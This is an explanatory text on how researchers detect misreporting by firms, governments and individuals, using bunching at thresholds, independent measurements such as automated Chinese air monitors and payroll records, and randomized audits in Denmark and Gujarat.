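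The types of firm on each side of the €6 million threshold might also differ. A company with many workers may find it harder to cheat, because any of them could report it to the authorities. If labor-intensive firms stayed above the threshold for that reason while others moved below it, the ratios would change in the observed directions even if nobody falsified an input. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because firms in sectors with more employees per firm did not bunch less. But they compared only 16 sectors, and firms within a sector can differ too. An earlier version of the analysis, in Almunia Candela's dissertation, *Size-Dependent Policies and Firm Behavior* (2013), provides better evidence because it also compares each firm with itself in other years. The patterns were broadly the same, and Almunia Candela concludes that firms responded mostly by changing their reports.

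Splitting a company could produce the same pattern without any false figures. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez mention anecdotal evidence that some Spanish owners split their companies to stay below the threshold. If an owner moves a labor-intensive department and its customers into a new company, wages fall and materials rise as a share of the old company's sales.

The accounts of firms above and below the threshold also differ far from it. Taxable profit averaged about 5 percent of revenue below €6 million and 6 percent above it, and the gap was nearly constant even among firms too large or too small to have joined the cluster. Reported value added was about 19 percent of revenue below the threshold and 22 percent above it. This suggests that many firms below the threshold were understating their profits, whether or not they had adjusted their revenue to stay below it.

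#### Why restaurants bunched less than metalworkers

When a Spanish company sells to another business, the buyer has a reason to record the purchase, because it can claim back the VAT. Firms also have to file a form listing what they bought from and sold to each trading partner, so the tax authority can compare the buyer's and seller's reports. People who eat at a restaurant can't claim back the VAT, so they have no reason to keep the receipt.

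In sectors that sell less than 10 percent of their output to consumers, such as metal manufacturing, the average cut in reported revenue was between €110,000 and €150,000. Among retailers, restaurants and hotels, which sell more than 80 percent to consumers, it was between €60,000 and €70,000.

Restaurants cluster less than metalworks below the threshold for stricter auditing, even though they can hide sales more easily. Avoiding the better auditors is only worthwhile if they would catch something, and at a restaurant they have few records to work with. A small cluster below a threshold can therefore mean that cheating is easy both above and below it.

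The same kind of test can be inconclusive when the threshold is a headcount. Almunia Candela found that French firms just below fifty employees had more fixed assets, such as machinery, per reported employee than firms just above. The firms below the threshold may have bought machines instead of hiring, or they may have left some workers out of the count. Only separate workforce records could reveal whether they had undercounted.

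### Pakistan's minimum tax

In Pakistan, the tax rules determined which figure was worth falsifying. For most of the period from 2006 to 2010, a corporation owed either 35 percent of its profit or 0.5 percent of its turnover (total sales), whichever was larger. The two amounts were equal when profit was 1.43 percent of turnover (0.5 ÷ 35).

Suppose a company has sales of 100 million rupees and a true profit of 3 million, on which it owes 1.05 million in tax. If it invents costs of 1.57 million, its reported profit falls to 1.43 million and its tax to 500,000. Inventing more costs would not lower its tax further, because it owes at least 500,000 based on its turnover. Companies that pad their costs should therefore cluster at a reported profit of 1.43 percent of sales.

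Honest companies have little reason to cluster there. A tax on true profit doesn't discourage production, because a company that keeps 65 percent of the gain from a sale still profits from it. A 0.5 percent tax on turnover discourages production only slightly.

Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014), in *Production vs Revenue Efficiency With Limited Tax Capacity*, found a large, sharp cluster at this point in the tax returns of Pakistani corporations. The cluster disappeared when the government temporarily removed the kink and moved when tax rates changed. According to the economics website VoxEU, it moved to 2.86 percent when the turnover tax rose to 1 percent in 2010. Among newly incorporated firms, which paid only 20 percent tax on profits, the cluster was at 2.5 percent.

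The minimum tax therefore caused the cluster, but companies did not necessarily pad their costs to join it. A company with a very low profit pays the same turnover tax even if it lists more costs, so it may not bother to list them all. If its true profit is 0.5 percent of sales and it stops listing costs once its reported profit falls to 1.43 percent, it joins the cluster without evading any tax. Best and colleagues tested for such "lazy reporting" and concluded that it was not an important factor.

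The Pakistani study estimates that taxing turnover instead of profit reduces evasion by up to 60 to 70 percent of corporate income. This result depends little on how strongly production responds to taxes, because firms have so little incentive to change production. That is the study's main advantage over the Spanish one, where firms could have really changed their behavior and the researchers had to look for signs of this in other accounts. But the Pakistani estimate may include lawful avoidance as well as evasion.

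### A charity threshold that lasted one year

Real cuts can have effects in later years that false figures don't. A charity that cancels its annual fundraising dinner to keep its income under a threshold may lose some donors for good. Holding the dinner and leaving the proceeds out of its report would not affect its income the next year.

This test works poorly at a permanent threshold, where a charity that misreports has a reason to do so every year. Changes to the IRS filing rules for American charities provided a better case. Before 2008, charities with receipts above $100,000 or assets above $250,000 had to file Form 990, which the IRS estimated took 260 hours, while smaller ones could file a short form that took 164. The IRS raised the receipts threshold to $1 million for 2008, then lowered it to $500,000 for 2009 and $200,000 from 2010 onward.

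Marx (2018), in *The Cost of Requiring Charities to Report Financial Information*, studied charities with receipts close to $500,000 in 2009. The share of them above that amount was 10.1 percentage points lower than the pattern among larger and smaller charities would predict. In later years, when $500,000 no longer mattered, the share was still about 2 points below the prediction (in 2010, about 52 percent instead of 54).

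Misreporting only in 2009 would not have affected the income reported for 2010, and postponing donations would have raised it, so some charities seem to have actually given up income. But only about a fifth of the original effect lasted. The rest could reflect false figures, postponed donations or real cuts from which charities quickly recovered, and Marx acknowledges that the estimates can't rule out some misreporting. A charity that had understated its income in 2009 might also have kept doing so for a few years to avoid a suspicious jump.

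For more than a decade after coming close to the old $100,000 threshold, charities were about 1.5 percentage points less likely than expected to report income above it. This is weaker evidence of lost growth, because the charities could have understated their income repeatedly.

Marx also found that close to 10 percent of the charities that should have grown past $100,000 disappeared from the data instead, for about a year and a half on average. A count of reports below the threshold would miss this response. Some of these charities may have filed late or not at all. Far more charities avoided the long form in this way than by reporting receipts just under the limit. Those that had filed it before rarely tried to avoid filing it again, which suggests that much of the burden was in setting up the necessary accounts.

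### Canadian debtors who reported low incomes

Later outcomes can also suggest that people had more money than they reported. In Canada, someone who can't pay their debts can offer creditors a "consumer proposal", a plan to repay part of the debt within five years and have the rest forgiven. Creditors usually reject an offer worth less than they would get if the person went bankrupt.

That amount depends on the debtor's surplus income, which is monthly income minus certain expenses and an allowance for family size. Bankrupt debtors with a surplus of $200 or more must pay half of it to their creditors every month. In September 2009 Canada extended these payments from 9 months to 21. A debtor with a $200 surplus would then pay $2,100 in total, while one just below $200 would still pay about $100 a month for nine months, or $900.

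Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts*, analyzed nearly half a million proposals from 2006 to 2019. Bunching below $200 appeared only after the change. By their main estimate, this bunching accounted for 7.9 percent of the proposals with a reported surplus between −$100 and $200, including 26 percent among the self-employed and 6.3 percent among wage earners.

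They then examined which debtors kept up their payments. Debtors who hid income would have a reserve for bad months, but those who had really cut their income to bring their surplus below $200 would not. After the change, the risk of default among debtors who reported a surplus between $0 and $200 fell by 7 percent relative to debtors who reported between −$400 and −$100, who had no new reason to misreport.

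Hidden income could explain this, but the effect is puzzlingly large. The 7 percent is an average over everyone who reported between $0 and $200, and most of them were probably honest. If 8 percent of them had hidden income and nobody else's risk changed, the risk for that 8 percent must have fallen by almost 90 percent. Some of the researchers' other estimates put the share of bunchers as high as 17.6 percent, which would still imply a fall of about 40 percent. The result is also barely statistically significant. And a debtor who turned down overtime before filing and accepted it again afterward would also be less likely to default, even though the report was accurate.

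Creditors also seem to have done some cross-checking. After the change, the odds that they rejected a proposal from a debtor just below $200 rose by about 45 percent if the debtor had above-median assets, and roughly tripled if the debtor had above-median home equity. Rejections didn't rise significantly for debtors just below $200 as a whole. Mikhed and colleagues suggest that creditors became suspicious when a low reported income didn't fit the rest of the file.

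Debtors must submit proposals through a licensed trustee, and trustees' fees are the same everywhere. Debtors who chose a distant trustee when closer ones were available bunched about 35 percent more. Bunching was also more common among clients of trustees whose earlier filings contained many round numbers (11.2 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for other trustees' clients). The researchers treat these patterns as suggestive evidence that some debtors sought out lenient trustees to help them commit fraud, though round numbers may just mean that a trustee was careless.

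### A figure that depends on the stock market

Companies have less freedom to misreport a figure that depends on their share price. Several American securities rules apply only to companies whose *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, is at least $75 million. One of these rules, from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, requires an outside auditor to vouch for the company's internal financial controls.

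In *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, Dharmapala (2023) collected public floats from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. There was no bunching before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, companies reported 151 more floats between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 expected, an excess of 13 percent. Almost all of the excess came before 2010.

Dharmapala estimates that companies reduced their float by up to $1.2 million, and considers this response modest. But that is 1.6 percent of the threshold, about the same proportion as the average response in Spain, so a public share price evidently doesn't prevent bunching.

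Companies can still influence the share price or the number of shares that count toward the float. Accounting studies that Dharmapala cites found that companies near the threshold released bad news in the quarter when their float is measured, and that insiders bought more of the shares. Both actions reduce the actual float. Companies also have some discretion over which large shareholders to count as insiders. Feng Gao, an accounting researcher, compared each company's reported float with a benchmark calculated from financial and ownership data, and found that companies likely to face high compliance costs counted more shares as belonging to insiders.

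The cluster of companies below $75 million could be small because complying with the rules was cheap or because reducing the float was expensive. As Dharmapala notes, we can't tell which from the number of companies in the cluster.

### Falsifying several figures at once

A company can pass the input-ratio test by hiding inputs along with sales. The company in the opening example could hide €350,000 of sales together with €280,000 of materials and €35,000 of wages. Its accounts would then be identical to those of a company that had really cut its sales to €5.9 million.

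A company that hides sales to save tax saves less if it keeps its accounts consistent. At a corporate tax rate of 35 percent, hiding only the sales saves €122,500. If the company also hides the matching materials and wages, it loses the deductions for them, and the saving falls to €12,250. It would also save some payroll tax, but it couldn't claim back the VAT on the hidden purchases.

A company that only wants to avoid a regulation can understate both its fuel use and its output in an emissions report without losing any money. But it will still want to deduct its whole fuel bill on its tax return, so a regulator who can see both documents may notice the unreported fuel.

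Stricter checks on one figure can also lead companies to falsify another. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite research by Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal in Ecuador, where firms that could no longer hide revenue from the tax authority reported higher costs instead. Slemrod and co-authors similarly found that small American businesses reported higher expenses after the IRS began to receive reports of their card sales, which left their taxable income almost unchanged.

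Cross-checks are harder to defeat when the matching figure comes from someone who would lose by falsifying it. A Spanish supplier who wants to hide a €50,000 sale to another business needs the customer to give up the VAT refund on it. The two could agree to split the tax saving, but the supplier would need a similar deal with every customer whose purchases it wanted to hide. People can lose even more by faking later outcomes. The Canadian debtors with hidden income would have had to default on purpose to look as poor as they claimed, and missing three monthly payments in a row would have canceled the plan that was going to erase the rest of their debts.

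## Comparing reports with a second measurement

If a company falsifies all its accounts consistently, it can pass any check that uses only those accounts, but not a comparison with someone else's measurement of the same quantity. In the ten-factory example, factory F emits 26,000 tons and reports 24,800. A regulator with its own gauge in F's chimney could subtract the reported figure from the measured one and find the 1,200-ton difference. It wouldn't need to estimate how the reports would look if there were no threshold.

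### What makes a second measurement useful

The regulator has to know how large the gauge's errors usually are. Suppose they are random, with a standard deviation of 750 tons a year. A gap of 1,200 tons between F's report and the gauge is suspicious but not conclusive, because about one honest factory in 18 would show a gap at least that large by chance. Across 100 factories, the standard deviation of the average error falls to about 75 tons, so the regulator can learn much more about the group than about F.

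Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the gauges share. If every gauge reads 5 percent high, every honest factory seems to underreport. Researchers can instead test whether the gap between reported and measured values differs across a threshold or changes after a new rule, since a constant error would affect both sides and both periods equally.

The two figures also have to cover the same substance, place and period. If a gauge measures only the main chimney and the report also includes the boiler house, the figures will differ even if the factory reports honestly. The factory must not control the gauge, including when it runs and what air passes through it.

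### Automatic monitoring in Chinese cities

China's local environmental offices used to collect readings from their own stations and pass them to the national government, which did not validate them. From 2012 the government linked the stations to a network that sends hourly readings to Beijing and the public in real time. An alert goes off if readings from nearby stations conflict. The first 74 cities had to join by January 1, 2013, and another 116 by January 1, 2014.

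*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) used the changeover to test the old reports. Cities kept the same instruments and methods for PM10, so the main change was that local officials could no longer easily alter or withhold the readings. The study compared PM10 at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched, adjusting for the station, the month and the weather.

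Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter after monitoring was automated, which is 35 percent of the post-automation average. If the whole jump came from more accurate reporting, the old reports had left out about a third of the pollution.

| Cities | Jump in reported PM10 (micrograms) | Change in satellite reading (typical value 0.56) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.9 | −0.005 |
| First wave | 27.5 | +0.026 |
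| Second wave | 64.7 | −0.030 |
| Switched exactly on the deadline | 57.1 | −0.003 |

The staggered dates help rule out a nationwide cause, such as a cold winter. Cities that switched in January 2013 reported roughly 24 to 32 percent more PM10 over the following year than the trend in cities still using the old system would predict. The jump was larger than average in the 84 cities that waited for their deadline. Officials in cities that switched earlier might have picked a clean season to hide the jump.

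The satellite readings measure how much particles in the air reduce the sunlight reaching the ground. None of the changes in the table is statistically significant, and the margin of error for all cities rules out a rise of more than about 7 percent. Monitors at US diplomatic missions in five cities showed no significant jump either.

The satellite evidence is weaker than it looks, because a satellite measures the whole column of air, not just the air at ground level. Once Greenstone and colleagues allow for permanent differences between stations, the correlation between satellite and station readings is only about 0.12, even after automation, so a real rise in PM10 might barely show in the satellite data. The unchanged instruments and the timing of the jump in cities that switched on different dates are stronger evidence.

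Automation also raised the minimum number of hourly readings for a valid day from 12 to 20, which made it harder to leave out bad hours. But missing data can't explain the whole jump. At stations that had few missing readings in the year before automation, the jump was still between 27 and 56 micrograms, depending on the cutoff for "few."

#### Falsification far from the blue-sky cutoff

The density test could detect misreporting only close to 150 micrograms, the limit for a blue-sky day. Ghanem and colleagues estimated about 8.5 false days a year in the average city, assuming that officials lowered no reading by more than 45 micrograms. Lowering the readings on all those days by the full 45 would reduce the city's annual average by only about one microgram. The jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated was about 35 times as large. The two studies cover different years and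 sets of cities, but that can hardly explain the gap. Most of the hidden pollution must have come from readings lowered by more than 45 micrograms or from days far from the cutoff.

One station in Zhuzhou reported an average of about 11 micrograms before automation, with little variation, and several times as much afterward. Its old reports would have passed a density test at 150 because none were close to that level. At a station in Shijiazhuang, readings rose from roughly 100 micrograms to between 200 and 800 as soon as the automated system started.

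The blue-sky score gave no extra credit for lowering a reading that was already under 150, so it doesn't explain why anyone would falsify such readings. Perhaps officials also wanted low annual averages, or found it easier to invent a whole series than to alter the readings for single days.

Greenstone and colleagues estimated a separate jump for each of 74 cities with no long gaps in their data. The jump was positive in more than 70 percent of them and significantly so in 33, where chance alone would produce about two. In 12 cities it exceeded 75 micrograms. The average was 29 micrograms, or 17 when more precise estimates get more weight. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps. Many of the estimates are imprecise, so the lack of a significant positive jump in the other 41 cities doesn't show that they reported honestly.

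At one station in Beijing, PM10 hardly changed after automation, although Beijing had one of the clearest breaks in the density test. These results are compatible because a city can shift its readings slightly across the cutoff on dozens of days without changing its average much.

The false figures probably also affected people's health decisions. Online searches for anti-haze masks tripled after automation, and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 percent. Some of these increases may have come from publicity about air pollution that accompanied the new system.

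### Readings from US diplomatic monitors

In 2008, the US embassy in Beijing began publishing hourly readings of PM2.5, particles up to 2.5 micrometers across. Four US consulates later did the same. Their figures were often higher than the official ones. According to Dialogue Earth, a Chinese vice minister, Wu Xiaoqing, said in 2012 that embassies and consulates that published such readings were violating diplomatic conventions and Chinese law. His objection was about who was allowed to release the readings and has no bearing on their accuracy.

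Some of the apparent disagreement came from the labels. According to ChinaFile's *China’s Air Pollution Reporting is Misleading*, the American index could label a day "very unhealthy" and the Chinese one "moderate" when both sides measured similar concentrations. The concentrations aren't fully comparable either, because a monitor on an embassy roof measures the air in one place and a city's figure is an average of several stations.

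Stoerk avoided this problem by comparing the digits in the two sets of data rather than the pollution levels. In many sets of numbers that vary widely, including pollution readings, about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9, a pattern called Benford's law. Beijing's official data fit this pattern poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013. The fit of the embassy's data did not change, so a change in the air probably did not cause the improvement. Stoerk concluded that misreporting in Beijing had likely ended in 2012. But the city began measuring air quality differently at the same time, which might have altered the digits even if the earlier reports had been honest.

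Turiel and Kaufmann (2021), in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, reached a less favorable conclusion about the period after automation. They compared hourly PM2.5 readings from Chinese and American monitors in five cities between January 2015 and June 2017. Their method estimates the usual relation between the two monitors and identifies hours that depart from it by a statistically significant amount, so a constant difference between the sites doesn't affect the result. Such hours were more common than chance would predict, and in four of the five cities the pattern pointed to underreporting by the local government, particularly when pollution was high.

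The two readings can also differ at such times without any misreporting. A plume of smoke may reach one monitor and miss the other, or the two instruments may differ more at high concentrations. Local plumes should raise the Chinese reading about as often as the American one, so they don't easily explain gaps that mostly go one way, but instruments that respond differently to heavy pollution could.

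If the finding is right, it is consistent with the evidence that automation improved the data. Automation protects a reading after the instrument has taken it, but someone can still spray water in front of the monitor, as Chinese media have described. Greenstone and colleagues suspect that such tricks are less common than false reporting was before automation.

### Two counts of French workers

Far more French firms report 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns. At 50 employees, firms must set up a works council, share profits with employees and take on other duties. Several economists have read this gap as a sign that firms stay small to avoid the duties, including Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2013) in an influential paper, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*. A later version of that study estimated that the rules cost 3.4 percent of France's GDP.

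*Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compares the headcounts on firms' tax returns with payroll records. Employers file both, but they have much less room to misreport in the payroll records, which list each worker's pay, hours and dates of employment. Workers' pensions depend on these records, and omissions can bring heavy fines. The headcount on the tax return generally doesn't affect a firm's tax, and tax inspectors rarely check it.

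The tax form asks for the average number of people employed at the end of each quarter, while France's statistical office had used the payroll records to calculate full-time equivalents, in which two half-time workers count as one. To make the two counts comparable, Askenazy and his co-authors used the records of individual jobs to calculate the figure each firm should have put on its tax form. In these recalculated figures, firms no longer clustered at 49 employees.

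Only 10 to 20 percent of firms reported exactly the recalculated number. Half of the firms with 30 to 70 employees were off by at most one, and three quarters by at most three. Small errors are common even at firms with 30 or 40 employees, which have nothing to gain from them. But the share of firms that reported too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on. The same pattern was weaker but still visible in firms that left out more than 20.

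Errors in the payroll records could also have hidden a real cluster of firms at 49 employees by recording some of them with slightly more or fewer. Those recorded with 48 would seem to have overstated their size by one, so overstatement by one should peak at 48, just as understatement by one peaks at 50. Askenazy and colleagues found no peak at 48.

The false counts seem to have helped firms avoid having a works council. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a policy brief on the same research, shows that the share of firms with a council jumps from about 25 percent to 60 percent where the *reported* headcount reaches 50. There is almost no jump where the actual number of full-time equivalents, which the law uses, reaches 50. That number is hard to calculate and isn't public, whereas anyone can look up the size class of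 most firms online. A union looking for firms that ought to have a council would probably rely on the published size class.

Firms that underreported kept growing about as fast as similar firms that didn't. This casts doubt on large estimates of the growth lost to the threshold, though the duties may still be costly for firms that comply. The payroll records also help explain Almunia Candela's finding about machinery per reported employee in French firms reporting just under 50 employees, since some of those firms had left workers out of the count.

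### Accurate readings at unrepresentative times

An accurate instrument can still give a misleading average if it runs only on certain days. EPA uses readings from state and local monitors to decide which American counties exceed the federal particle standards, and those counties face expensive pollution controls. Many sites measured only every sixth day because this cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. EPA publishes the schedule of monitoring days in advance.

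*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored days with the other five days of the cycle around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. The satellite's errors matter less here than in the Chinese study, because there is no reason to expect them to follow a six-day cycle. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap closed around 490 sites that stopped monitoring, although the six-day monitoring calendar continued.

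The gap closed mainly because pollution rose on what had been monitoring days. Polluters therefore seem to have made real but very brief emissions cuts on those days, without emitting more on other days to compensate. These estimates are less precise than the main result.

The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's PM2.5 had been above the annual standard of 15 micrograms in the previous month. If ground-level pollution varied in the same proportion, a monitor would understate the true average by about 6 percent, enough for a county averaging 15.8 micrograms to record 14.9 and meet the standard.

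Local governments may have helped coordinate these cuts. When they expect bad air, they issue warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitoring day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings alone probably don't explain the gap. More frequent monitoring may be a fairly cheap remedy. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3 percent and not statistically significant.

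#### Monitors that stop before bad days

A local agency can also keep a high-pollution day out of its data by not measuring. In September 2013, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in New Jersey as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A nearby air monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days, starting three days before the lanes closed. EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

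In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether one air-quality monitor tended to stop recording when the authorities expected bad air. It normally recorded data on 88 percent of days, but this rate was almost a third lower on the days of 21 pollution alerts. To test whether the drop could be chance, they assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4 percent of these trials produced a change in monitoring around the alerts as large as the real one.

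The researchers then ran the test on 1,359 monitors. That many tests will produce dozens of false alarms, so they also looked at where the suspicious monitors were. These clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, although the test didn't use location, and were more common in counties that already violated the air standards.

EPA generally lets a monitor miss up to 25 percent of its required readings each quarter and ignores the gaps. Mu and colleagues filled in some of the missing days at the suspicious monitors with readings from other monitors within 20 miles. On 23 percent of those days, the filled-in PM2.5 level was above 15 micrograms per cubic meter.

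EPA officials suggested to the researchers that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for an expected pollution episode. The researchers replied that such maintenance, if anything, made the monitors miss the peak. The data don't show what the agencies intended, but the recorded average is too low either way.

#### Power plants and the wind

Even a continuous monitor can miss pollution that the wind carries away from it. *Go with the Wind* (Sun, 2025) studied American coal-fired power plants from 2011 to 2022. Instruments in the plants' chimneys send hourly emissions data to the government, so Sun could compare a plant's emissions with the direction of the wind between the plant and the nearest monitor in a national network.

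When the wind was one standard deviation more favorable to a plant, the plant emitted 0.8 percent more sulfur dioxide and 0.4 percent more nitrogen oxides. It burned no more fuel, but it released more of both pollutants per unit of fuel. Sun infers that plants partly switched off their pollution controls. Carbon dioxide per unit of fuel, which those controls don't affect, stayed the same. Emissions from gas-fired plants, which are cleaner and have less pollution to hide, did not change with the wind.

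Sun cites an estimate that removing a ton of sulfur dioxide costs between $84 and $265. At that cost, a plant would save about $7 to $23 a day by emitting an extra 172 pounds, the average effect. With savings this small, either a few plants respond strongly and most don't, or something else links the wind to emissions.

Sun's comparisons between groups of plants only partly support the idea that regulation drives the behavior. The effect was significant where the plant and the monitor were in the same state, but not where they were in different states. In pounds, the effect was also larger in counties that violated the air standards than in other counties. But plants in the violating counties emit about twice as much sulfur dioxide to begin with, and as a share of those emissions the effect was nearly the same in both groups. For nitrogen oxides, the effect as a share of emissions was about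 twice as large in the violating counties, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the groups differ.

### China's monitoring rules in 2026

China has since extended automatic monitoring and tightened the rules for anyone who takes measurements. A national regulation in force since January 1, 2026, covers both government monitoring and the monitoring companies must do themselves, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China establishes a national environmental monitoring system*. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on ecological environment monitoring* (2025) adds that firms offering monitoring services must register with the authorities and have suitable equipment and staff. Penalties apply to individuals as well as organizations and include fines and, in serious cases, bans from the industry (CGTN, 2026). The regulation also encourages inspectors to use remote sensing, which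 doesn't depend on the company's cooperation.

The Ecological and Environmental Code, in force since August 15, 2026, prohibits more than falsifying records. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) lists interfering with sampling, substituting samples and altering monitoring conditions among the prohibited practices. The ban on altering monitoring conditions would presumably cover spraying water near a station. It is less clear whether the ban covers running a factory cleanly only while someone is measuring.

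On September 19, 2026, the environment ministry announced a campaign against fraud by monitoring agencies, which the minister, Huang Runqiu, called a serious problem. The agencies must first inspect themselves and list the problems they find. The authorities will then order corrections, punish violations and spot-check for problems the agencies concealed.

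## Experiments with random audits

A regulator that can't measure every factory's emissions can audit a random sample. Suppose 1,000 factories report emissions just under 25,000 tons. The regulator has engineers check the fuel records of 100 factories chosen at random, and they find that 12 emitted more than 25,000 tons. Because the sample was random, about 12 percent of the other 900 reports should also be false, give or take six percentage points. If the engineers had instead audited the 100 most suspicious factories and found 40 false reports, the regulator would know very little about the remaining 900.

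A lottery also lets researchers measure how audits affect later reports. Before the audits, the 100 factories chosen and the other 900 differ only by chance. If the 100 report higher emissions the next year and the 900 don't, the audits are the likely reason.

The gap between a report and its audited value includes only the misreporting that auditors can detect. They may miss coal that a factory bought for cash if it kept no receipt. Some of the gap may also come from honest mistakes.

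### The Danish tax experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analyzed an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Tax inspectors thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half.

Employers, banks and other third parties report 95 percent of all income in Denmark to the tax authority. An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* puts the evasion rate at 0.3 percent for this income and 37 percent for income that only the taxpayer reports. The overall rate is therefore only about 2 percent, but the 5 percent of income that people report themselves accounts for more than 85 percent of the evasion.

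These rates don't prove that third-party reporting makes people report honestly, because nobody assigned it at random. People who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat. The 37 percent figure is also probably too low, since inspectors would miss cash that never reached a bank account or an invoice.

The experiment produced stronger evidence the next year, when the tax authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both halves of the sample. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipients would be audited. The recipients had already earned the income they were about to declare, so they could change only what they reported. The letters raised self-reported income, and the threat of a certain audit raised it more. An audit the year before also led people to report more of this income. Neither the letters nor the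 earlier audits affected income that third parties reported, as one would expect if people were hiding almost none of it.

### Bunching before and after the audits

The audits also let Kleven and his co-authors test directly how much of the bunching at a tax kink comes from evasion. Each audited taxpayer has a reported income and one the inspectors determined, so researchers can draw the bar chart with each. People who hid income to get down to the kink move away from it in the corrected chart, while those who got there lawfully stay.

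The Danish study used two large kinks in the tax schedule. The marginal tax rate rose from 49 to 62 percent for self-employed people entering the top bracket, and from 28 to 43 percent for income from shares.

In a hypothetical example, a carpenter and a consultant would each have earned 330,000 kroner in a year when the top tax bracket begins at 318,700. The carpenter doesn't report 11,300 kroner of payments and saves about 7,000 in tax. The consultant postpones a job worth 11,300 from December to January. Both report an income of 318,700. An inspector who finds the missing payments in the carpenter's bank account will correct his income to 330,000, but will have no reason to change the consultant's.

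Suppose that 300 people report incomes close to the kink and that 200 would have done so without it, so the excess mass is 100. If 285 people remain there after the audits, the excess falls to 85, and detectable evasion explains 15 percent of the original excess. The drop of 15 people doesn't depend on the counterfactual distribution, which is the weakest part of most bunching studies. If the true counterfactual were 180 instead of 200, the same drop would reduce the excess from 120 to 105, and detectable evasion would explain 12.5 percent.

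In the Danish data, most of the bunching remained after the audit corrections. Kleven and colleagues conclude that higher tax rates increase evasion, but that this effect is small compared with the effect on lawful avoidance and real behavior.

This result is compatible with a high rate of evasion on self-reported income, because the test detects only the evasion that people adjust to reach the kink. Carpenters who hide a third of their cash jobs whether they earn 200,000 kroner or 500,000 don't pile up at any particular income.

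The corrected chart still includes undetected evasion, which looks like a lawful response. If inspectors caught only one in three of the people who misreported to reach the kink in the example, evasion would explain 45 percent of the pile instead of 15 percent. Evasion would explain the whole pile only if inspectors caught just 15 percent of those people. That could happen where people deal mostly in cash, but it is less plausible where income passes through bank accounts that inspectors can examine.

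The corrected chart also doesn't show which lawful response people chose. A consultant who delayed a job looks the same as one who turned it down. Much of the remaining bunching probably came from changes in the timing of income, given Le Maire and Schjerning's finding about self-employed Danes.

The Danish result doesn't hold at every kink. False reports were the main cause of the sharp bunching at the Earned Income Tax Credit kink, where people gained by inventing income instead of hiding it.

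### When the plant hires the auditor

The Danish inspectors worked for the government. Many regulators rely instead on private auditors whom the regulated companies choose and pay, so the audits can be as unreliable as the companies' own reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines third-party pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the plant and the state regulator.

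The rules let the regulator bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and they limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant. But plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At the prices plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

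The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- A lottery assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, at the same places in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks.
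- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

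#### Readings just below the standard

The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. At plants that hired their own auditors, 73 percent of the audit readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, and only 7 percent were above it. When the colleges measured the same plants, 19 percent of the readings were in that range and 59 percent were above the limit.

The audit readings clustered just below the limit, whereas the repeat measurements were spread widely and included more very low readings. Plants can save money by cleaning their gases no more than the law requires, but if that explained the cluster, the repeat measurements should have clustered there too. Some auditors apparently reported a narrow pass even for very clean plants because that was cheaper than measuring.

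The auditors also underreported other pollutants. The table covers five measures of water pollution and three of air pollution.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Lottery, central pay and repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False passes (difference) | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

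The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80 percent. This figure compares two groups of plants in the same season, not the same plants before and after the reform. Week-to-week changes in pollution can make a plant pass one test and fail the next without any misreporting, but they should produce false failures about as often as false passes.

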